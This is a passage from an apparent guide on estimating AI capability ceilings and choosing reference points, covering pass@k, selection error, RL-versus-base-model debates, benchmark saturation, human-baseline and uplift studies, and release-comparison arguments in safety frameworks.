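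A patient who receives ten different diagnoses has no such way to check which one is right. The problem is extreme in multiple-choice tests, because ten independent random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The user must also be free to try again, and an attacker whose first failure alerts the defenders may never get to make the other nine attempts.

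Many real checks fall in between. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 10 per cent of attempts, and a checking program accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 9 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The first accepted answer will therefore be right half the time, however many attempts the budget allows, while pass@k climbs towards 100 per cent as attempts increase. With an imperfect check, the evaluator should score the system's final answer. That score can be far below pass@k, as it was for OpenAI's o1-ioi, which often failed to pick out its best programs.

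### Selection error

Suppose an evaluator tries ten set-ups, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent, and runs each on its own 50 tasks. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 7.1 points, so some set-ups will score higher than others by luck. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or about 61 per cent. An evaluator who reports that score as the ceiling overstates it by about 11 points.

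The error grows with the number of set-ups and shrinks with the number of tasks. These are the average best scores when every set-up has a true rate of 50 per cent:

| Set-ups tried | 50 tasks each | 200 tasks each | 1,000 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| 10 | 61 | 55 | 52 |
| 20 | 63 | 57 | 53 |
| 100 | 68 | 59 | 54 |

Pass@k takes the best of many results, as does picking the highest-scoring set-up. With a reliable check, the gain from pass@k is real, because the check will also pick out the right attempt on new tasks. A set-up that scored highest by luck won't keep that advantage on new tasks.

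Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the set-up on one set of tasks and scoring it on another, as in the final run after elicitation. In the example, the winning set-up would average the correct 50 per cent on the new tasks. When the set-ups really differ, 50 tasks may be too few to identify the best one, so the new score may be lower than the best set-up would have achieved. The score is still a fair estimate for the chosen set-up, and therefore a sound lower bound on the ceiling.

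Running every set-up on the same tasks also helps, because an unusually easy set of tasks then raises all the scores and has less influence on which set-up scores highest. But it still raises that set-up's score, so the evaluator needs new tasks for the final figure.

### The Capability Frontier

Decision analysts call selection error the optimizer's curse. It was already familiar from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, June 2026) tries to correct both this error and the underestimate that comes from testing one model once. The researchers, who all list the company Martian as an affiliation, ran each of 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, which covered coding, reasoning, medicine and other subjects.

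They wanted to know how well somebody could do who always knew which model to use for each question. If μₙₗ is the true chance that model l answers question n correctly, and there are N questions, then

frontier score = (1/N) × Σₙ maxₗ μₙₗ.

Suppose model A has a 90 per cent chance of answering one question correctly and a 20 per cent chance on another, while model B has chances of 40 and 80 per cent. On their own, the models average 55 and 60 per cent. Using A for the first question and B for the second raises the average to 85 per cent.

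We can't observe a model's true chance of answering a question correctly, only estimate it from an average over ten runs. Picking the highest of 21 estimates introduces selection error on every question, because the highest estimate tends to be too high. If all 21 models had a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, the highest of their ten-run averages would typically be about 79 per cent.

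Fowler and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a curve to how the frontier score falls as the number of runs increases, then reading off the level the curve approaches. As a check, they built a statistical model in which each question has a topic and a difficulty, and each AI model has an aptitude for each topic. The correction was small. It lowered the average frontier score from 89.4 to 88.8, and the largest change was on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, from 53.6 to 49.1. Most models either nearly always or nearly never solved a given question, so luck had little effect on the scores.

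The correction is uncertain. By the researchers' own analysis, the error follows a simple curve only with about 50 runs or more, and they had ten. They used a more flexible curve, but it has five adjustable parameters, which is a lot to fit to so few points.

| How the answer is chosen | Average score | Average cost per question | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4 | $0.17 | – |
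| Best model for each question, known in advance | 88.8 | $0.08 | 54% |
| Any right answer from one run of every model | 91.7 | $0.93 | 66% |
| Any right answer from ten runs of every model | 95.2 | $9.34 | 82% |

The percentages in the last column make the gains look larger than the scores do, because each is an average of 16 separate reductions. On a C++ benchmark, the frontier raised the score from 95.1 to 99.3, removing 86 per cent of the errors. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the score by almost twice as many points, from 40.8 to 49.0, but removed only 14 per cent of the errors. Calculating the reductions from the average scores gives 36 and 73 per cent, instead of 54 and 82.

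The 82 per cent figure also depends on a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing. Fowler and colleagues state both assumptions. Even with a free judge, running every model ten times costs about 55 times as much as running the best one once, so this figure doesn't fit the abstract's description of a matched-cost comparison. Fowler and colleagues believe that querying the models one at a time and stopping at the first right answer would achieve the same gains for much less.

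Some of the gain could come from guessing. One run of every model was enough to score 100 per cent on GPQA Diamond, but its science questions have four options each, so 21 random guesses, one per model, would include the right answer 99.8 per cent of the time. The rise on BigCodeBench from 35.8 to 77.5 with ten runs of every model is more meaningful, because a wrong program seldom passes its tests by luck.

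The 54 per cent figure doesn't depend on a judge, but it does depend on knowing in advance which model suits each question. Fowler and colleagues didn't build a system that can do this. Their 88.8 is therefore an upper limit on what choosing among these models could achieve with one run per question, and a working system would probably score between 82.4 and 88.8. Only a working system's score would be a lower bound on the ceiling. The models, which include GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier, so a single current model may already do better than all of them combined.

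In the researchers' simulations, choosing among models helped most when the questions covered many topics, and hardly at all when they covered one. An evaluator can reasonably concentrate on one or two strong models for a narrow benchmark, but has reason to test more for a broad one.

### Does reinforcement learning raise the ceiling?

Repeated runs are also central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This training clearly raises a model's score on a single attempt, but perhaps only by making the model more reliable at problems the base model could already sometimes solve.

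Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions in mathematics, and made similar comparisons in programming and visual reasoning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models scored higher with few attempts, but as the number of attempts grew, the models they had started from caught up and usually overtook them. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems at successive points in training.

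| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, training nearly tripled the model's score with one attempt but lowered its score with 256 attempts by 5 points. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. Favourable prompting doesn't explain how the base models caught up, because they were given plain prompts without solved examples, which usually puts base models at a disadvantage.

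Yue and colleagues conclude that current training adds no new reasoning ability and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their evidence for the first claim is stronger. When they tried six training algorithms on the same model, training made little difference to pass@256 on Omni-MATH, which ended up between 67.0 and 69.7, compared with 69.1 for the base model. Losses were larger in other tests, reaching about 9 points for a 32-billion-parameter model on the Minerva benchmark.

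By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions, stayed well above its base model at every k. This fits the durable gains that Hochlehnert and colleagues, and Wang and Heckel, found for models trained this way.

### Lucky answers

A base model might reach a high pass@k partly by guessing. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by reading the models' reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and for 5 of 6 from the AIME. The researchers also got similar results in programming, where guessing rarely works.

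Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the same check on a much larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. If d of n attempts meet that standard, d replaces c in the pass@k formula. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each one several times, and checked some of its hardest decisions themselves.

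Under the ordinary measure, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, as in the earlier work. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is better evidence because those problems came out after the base model was trained, so it can't have memorised them. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and another easier benchmark, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

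This is a reasonable objection to pass@k in mathematics, but it rests on one pair of models and a fallible judge. The judge is itself a reasoning model and may find the trained model's style easier to follow. The stricter measure is also more useful to somebody who needs a proof, and therefore sound reasoning, than to somebody who can verify the final number and may not care how the model found it.

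### Problems beyond the base model's reach

A limitation of the usual training method helps explain these results. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every attempt fails, they all score zero, which is also the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem, even though it most needs to learn from the problems it can't yet solve.

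Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a way to raise a model's ceiling. They used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, gave the model worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while the new method raised it by 9.8. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

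Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a gain without a teacher. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, so they knew all its training data. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to a single letter. On 80 new problems, the starting model solved 17.5 per cent within 1,024 attempts and none at the two hardest of five levels. The trained model could reliably solve problems at those two levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several rewriting steps into one. They saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

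The harder problems in the string task were hard because the model's output was limited to 256 tokens, too few for the step-by-step solution. With a longer limit, the starting model might have solved some of them step by step. So the result shows that training raised what the model could do within 256 tokens, but not how much it would add without that limit.

Other work suggests the same for longer training. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project whose researchers found that prolonged reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model had missed in extensive sampling. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), that gain came on letter puzzles, where the base model was already weak. In that paper's own experiment, a model trained in stages learned to solve an entire family of artificial problems designed to require a new strategy.

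Tool use may also make a difference. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, and varied the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. Some questions need two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality, and no number of single-search attempts can replace the second search.

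With 64 attempts and up to five rounds, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 such questions, and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. By the earlier formula for paired results, the gain of 4 points has a standard error of 2.4, so it could be due to chance. The comparison with a third version, which had learned from worked examples of the same training questions, is more convincing. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the third version missed, and missed only one that the third version solved. On plain mathematics, the original and the reinforcement-trained model each solved 84 of 100 questions, but neither had trained on mathematics for this study, so that tie is weak evidence for or against Yue and colleagues' claim.

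### Where the dispute stands

Work from the second half of 2026 supports much of what Yue and colleagues found. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before a short course of training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts, and an average of 23.5 per cent of its individual attempts succeeded. However, the paper also reports that longer training can add modest real improvements in reasoning.

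*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach, and it loses the rare approach that used to work. The paper proposes a way to prevent this, which preserves the base model's existing abilities but doesn't add new ones.

Most of the results fit the view that short training on mathematics mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. With longer training, a little teaching, or tasks that reward new combinations of steps, a model can learn to solve problems that the starting model failed hundreds of times. All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is still unknown how far the largest commercial models have moved beyond their own base models.

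Much of the disagreement about estimating a ceiling goes away once the number of attempts is fixed. If a user gets one attempt, the rise from 10.2 to 28.3 on Omni-MATH is a real gain in capability, even if the base model could already produce every solution with enough attempts. If a user can make 256 attempts and check them all, the base model may be the better choice. An evaluator with access to both models should test both with the larger number of attempts, since the trained model's score alone could understate the ceiling.

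### Saturated benchmarks

Repeated runs do not help once a model solves nearly every task. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that it can no longer separate them. A benchmark that separates models on one attempt can be saturated when each model gets 256. In the results for Qwen2.5-7B, every version solved 95 to 97 per cent of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, which left little room for the scores to show any expansion of ability.

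The Epoch Capabilities Index relates a model's ability to its benchmark score with an S-shaped curve, so on a saturated benchmark a difference in ability can barely change the score. With a slope of 2, a model whose ability is 2 units above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 98 per cent, and one 3 units above it about 99.8 per cent. On 100 tasks, that is a difference of fewer than two correct answers, while the same one-unit gap around the middle of the scale would produce a difference of dozens.

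A high score on a saturated benchmark is still a valid lower bound on capability, but the upper end of the estimate is very uncertain. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80 per cent of METR's tasks, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours.

Evaluators usually respond to benchmark saturation with harder tasks, but these are expensive to write and models soon saturate them too. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) cites an analysis that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. The paper tests whether evaluators can learn more from the old tasks by looking at how a model solved them.

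The researchers recreated saturation from past results. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and counted a task as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They measured the new models' true ability by their results on the remaining, harder tasks, and withheld this measure from the prediction methods. Each method had only the known abilities of the older models and transcripts of saturated tasks that a model had solved correctly.

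In the most successful method, a language model compared two transcripts of the same task and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers then used the older models to convert these judgements into ability scores. For 16 new models in science, mathematics, coding and computer security, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assumed every new model was as good as the average older one. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units of ability.

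The baseline, which is the older models' average, is easy to beat because new models are usually better than old ones. Adding the usual half-year of progress to that average would make a fairer baseline, and the judge's advantage over it would probably be smaller. Still, the judge did well on coding and security tasks, with errors of 0.14 and 0.26, against 2.14 and 1.39 for the baseline. In science and mathematics, its advantage wasn't statistically significant.

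Much of the useful information was in the models' written reasoning. Hiding it raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 on coding tasks and from 0.27 to 0.94 on science questions. This matters because developers of the strongest commercial models often don't release the full reasoning. Even so, with the reasoning hidden for every model, the method beat the simple assumption for all six commercial models tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

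The method failed badly on the first reasoning models in early 2025. With models from late 2024 as the reference, it underestimated the mathematical ability of five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, with an average squared error of 6.20. The error was 0.24 for three non-reasoning models from the same months. Removing the unfamiliar reasoning text only reduced the error to 3.37, so that text explains only part of the failure.

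An evaluator can use transcripts to compare models of a familiar kind when harder tasks aren't ready. But a low estimate from this method shouldn't be used as an upper bound on what a new kind of model can do, because the method relies on older models, which may solve problems differently. Even a small set of harder tasks that the new model sometimes fails would be better evidence.

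## Choosing the reference: people, no AI, or an earlier model

An evaluator can test both systems with equal care and still answer the wrong question, because the choice of reference determines what the difference between them means. Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with a stated alternative. Suppose 20 per cent of people complete a difficult task with only the internet, 35 per cent with last year's model, and 40 per cent with this year's. The new model's uplift is then 20 percentage points over the internet alone, but only 5 over last year's model.

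Someone who wants to know what AI has added to people's abilities needs the 20-point figure. A company that already pays for last year's model and is considering an upgrade needs the 5-point figure. A government worried about misuse may need both, because the 20 points measure the help AI now gives and the 5 points measure how much of that help is new.

The smaller difference is also much harder to detect. If the two success rates are p₁ and p₂, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level needs roughly

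n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. Comparing the new model with the internet alone takes about 80 people per group, and comparing it with last year's model takes about 1,470. If an evaluator made the second comparison with only 80 per group and measured the true 5 points, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −10 to 20. The result would be "no significant difference", which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the new model adds nothing.

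Uplift studies compare people who have an AI system with people who don't. To compare AI working alone with people, an evaluator needs a human baseline, meaning the scores of people who attempt the same tasks. The two clinical studies of OpenEvidence had no human baseline because the doctors judged answers but didn't write any.

### Which people, and under what conditions

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. These adults would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. The comparison can show how a system performs relative to the general population, but not whether it is as good as a specialist.

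*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, uses specialists instead. Its developers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task with the same time limit, computing resources and AI coding assistant, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

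Using the best expert attempt as the baseline sets a higher standard than using the average expert score, for the same reason that the best of several noisy scores overstates a model's ability. If experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, the better of two attempts averages about 68. An AI system that scored 65 on its only attempt would beat the typical expert but fall short of that baseline. The best attempt is a reasonable standard for claiming that AI surpasses experts, but a poor one for estimating whether AI could do an ordinary researcher's job.

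People can also underperform in a test, just as a badly prompted model can. If they are rushed, poorly paid or unfamiliar with the software, the AI looks more capable by comparison, which flatters a product in an advertisement but makes a model seem more dangerous in a safety evaluation. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, evaluators should therefore report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had, along with any differences between the human test and the AI test. Evaluators who can't run a human comparison must explain why and give another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

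### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

A series of persuasion experiments shows how much it can matter which people an AI is compared with. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had online participants rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a persuader, and rate it again. The participants weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The effects below are changes in agreement compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

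| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
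| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were the top 87 of 1,154 entrants, and the debaters included four world champions. During coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The 4.1-point lead comes from the coaching study alone. Measured the same way, the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points rather than 4.6, but the debaters' own improvement of 1.0 point could have been due to chance.

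The AI outperformed every group, but its lead over random laypeople was nearly twice its lead over elite debaters. The choice of human baseline therefore changes the size of the result but not its direction. A study that tested only laypeople would have provided no basis for claims about experts.

The conditions mattered even more than the choice of people. The AI wrote replies of 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted result is the better one for judging whether AI argues better word for word, but the unrestricted result is more useful to a campaign choosing between canvassers and a chatbot, which would have no reason to slow the chatbot down. The experiment may also have slowed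 the people more than a real campaign would, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

In a separate experiment, 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 for donations to that charity. Each participant had a £1 bonus to keep or give away. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers knew the cause, but text was presumably not the medium they knew best, as canvassers do much of their work face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to text conversations between strangers, and note that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

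When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. They could no longer detect any difference in donations.

### Forecasters, alone and in teams

In forecasting, it also matters whether the reference is one person or a group, because a group usually does better than its typical member as individual errors partly cancel out. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that its main comparison set a single model's forecast against the median of a crowd of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The objection is fair if the question is whether a model can match one expert, but the crowd is the right reference for whether an organisation could replace its panel of experts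 with one model.

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026, the professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions that the bots received. In the summer round, the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question. Because both sides competed as teams, this result doesn't establish whether the best bot alone could match the professionals' combined forecast.

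Metaculus also runs an open tournament, the Metaculus Cup, where the same result can look excellent or mediocre depending on the comparison group. One of its plain bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished 33rd in spring 2026. It was in the top 3 per cent of the 1,130 participants, but in the bottom half of the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The smaller group is the better reference for skill, because someone who answers only a handful of questions is unlikely to rank high.

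### Developers working without AI

The most direct way to measure what AI adds is to have people do the same kind of work with and without it. METR did this with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When they could use AI, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to save time, but their tasks took 19 per cent longer with it.

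METR began a larger study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. They had newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported the results in a February update:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
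| 47 new developers, later study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates moved from a slowdown to a speed-up, but METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

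If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a study can miss much of the benefit. Suppose AI halves the time on 20 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and saves 5 per cent on the other 80. The true saving is 14 per cent, but if the developer submits only the 80, the study will find 5 per cent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some evidence of this pattern in METR's data. The estimated speed-up was 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks resemble those, including them would raise the estimate, though perhaps not by much.

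METR therefore regards its later figures as a likely lower bound on the speed-up for these developers. The 2025 result comes from one group of experts who worked on code they knew well and used models that are now far behind the frontier, so it can't be used as an upper bound on what AI can do for programmers.

Time saved may also differ from value gained. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (what respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable). A developer with an agent may quickly finish tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. The agent has saved a great deal of time compared with doing those tasks by hand, but the gain may be modest compared with what the developer would have done that day without it.

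### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

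The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from three developers, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. For the internet group, the researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. This makes the comparison clean, but people who search the web outside a trial now see those summaries by default, so "the internet alone" is becoming an artificial condition.

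Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, this is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

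Other measures suggest a modest benefit. On the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

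The pooled result makes an increase of more than 2.6-fold unlikely for similar beginners who use the same models after four hours of training. It doesn't rule out a larger increase with newer models, more practised users or systems built for biology. Participants struggled to get accurate help on some tasks, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. But heavier users did no better, so more use of the same kind probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could enable.

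### Comparing a new model with an older one

When people refuse to work without AI, an evaluator can give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, participants could not keep the tasks best suited to AI out of the study.

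This result can't be compared with the 2025 slowdown because the reference is different. Converting it to a speed-up over no AI would require another experiment, which is missing, comparing Opus 4.6 with no AI on the same task. If that experiment found that Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast, the speed-up from Fable 5 over no AI would be about 1.5 × 1.8, or 2.7 times. The 1.8 figure also applies to only one task and one level of performance. If the program was already close to its fastest possible speed, the Fable 5 group might have reached that level much sooner and still finished with only a slightly better program.

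### "No more capable than a tested model"

Earlier models are also the usual reference when a developer wants to release a model without repeating every safety test. The developer argues that a full assessment found the earlier model's risk acceptable, and that the new model is no more capable in any way that matters to that risk, so its risk is acceptable too.

The European Union accepts a version of this argument in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market but doesn't require developers to repeat earlier assessments that still apply. Developers must normally also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they are exempt from this if the model is "already proven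 comparably safe" or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. They may also be exempt from publishing summaries if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that similarity between models depends on comparable benchmark scores and other characteristics, such as architecture. Developers usually have that information only about their own models, so the reference will mostly be an earlier or larger model from the same company. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the rules, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and protects Sonnet in a similar way, it can apply the finding to Sonnet. This argument is safest when it goes from a stronger model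 to a weaker one, as it does here. It is less safe when a new model merely matches an old one on benchmarks, because the new model may have strengths that the benchmarks don't cover.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- The assessment of R was sound, and people haven't since found ways to get much more out of R.
- The benchmarks cover the abilities that create the risk and aren't saturated.
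- The evaluator elicited N at least as thoroughly as R.
- N will have safeguards at least as strong and no wider access. A model that anyone can download carries different risks from an equally capable one that its developer can monitor.

The comparison must also be precise enough. If N passes unless it is significantly better than R, small, noisy tests make it easier to pass, since they seldom find significant differences. It is safer to require the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference to lie below the permitted increase. In the opening example, ruling out an increase of 5 points over last year's 35 per cent would take about 700 people per group even if the measured difference were zero. Benchmarks make such precision practical, but they measure a model's answers, not what people manage to do with them.

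### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. The reference may be the internet, the developer's own earlier models or a rival's model. The argument for using marginal risk is that if an equally capable model is already available to everyone, withholding a second one deprives its users of some benefit and protects hardly anybody.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed this reasoning. The company could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

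The argument is weaker when the existing model is expensive, closely monitored or likely to be withdrawn, because a second model then gives misusers an option they didn't have. Developers can also use the argument to justify each other's releases. If developer A releases a model because B's is no safer, and B then releases a stronger one because A's is nearly as strong, each can truthfully say it added little risk, even though the total risk grows.

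A different choice of reference could have changed companies' decisions about safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If each company had asked only whether its model would help novices more than competitors' models would, it might have concluded that no new safeguards were needed.

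### How small steps add up

The same problem can arise within one company. Suppose 35 per cent of novices complete a dangerous task with a developer's model, and the developer judges the risk acceptable after a full assessment. It then releases any new model that raises the success rate by no more than 5 percentage points over the previous one.

| Model | Success rate (%) | Increase over previous model | Increase over fully assessed model |
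|---|---|---|---|
| Fully assessed | 35 | – | – |
| Successor 1 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Successor 2 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Successor 3 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| Successor 4 | 55 | 5 | 20 |
| Successor 5 | 60 | 5 | 25 |
| Successor 6 | 65 | 5 | 30 |

All six successors pass, and together they add 30 points, but nobody decides that a 65 per cent success rate is acceptable. This can happen even if the developer acts in good faith, and frequent releases make it more likely because they divide the same progress into smaller steps.

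Comparing each model with its predecessor still has advantages. The biology trial took eight weeks and 153 people, while a developer can run two models through a set of benchmarks in days. Running both models on the same tasks cancels out some flaws in the test, such as questions that are too easy for both. The comparison also directs attention to what has changed, where new dangers are most likely to appear.

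A fixed reference keeps most of these advantages and prevents the drift. The developer compares every new model with the last one that had a full assessment, instead of the last one it released. In the table, successor 1 passes with an increase of 5 points, and successor 2 fails with an increase of 10. Successor 2 then needs its own full assessment, and if the developer finds its risk acceptable, it becomes the new reference. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, worked this way. A new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was notably more capable than the last model that had one, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

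Six months of better elicitation can raise the old model's score too. Suppose the old model was fully assessed and scored 35 when the developer accepted its risk. With a newer scaffold, it scores 50 and the new model scores 52. The new model is only 2 points ahead of the old one but 17 points above the score the developer accepted. The developer should therefore keep 35 as a fixed baseline, alongside the old model. If the old model now scores above that baseline, the developer has to reassess the old model's risk before using it to justify another release.

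## Wording the result and deciding when to test again

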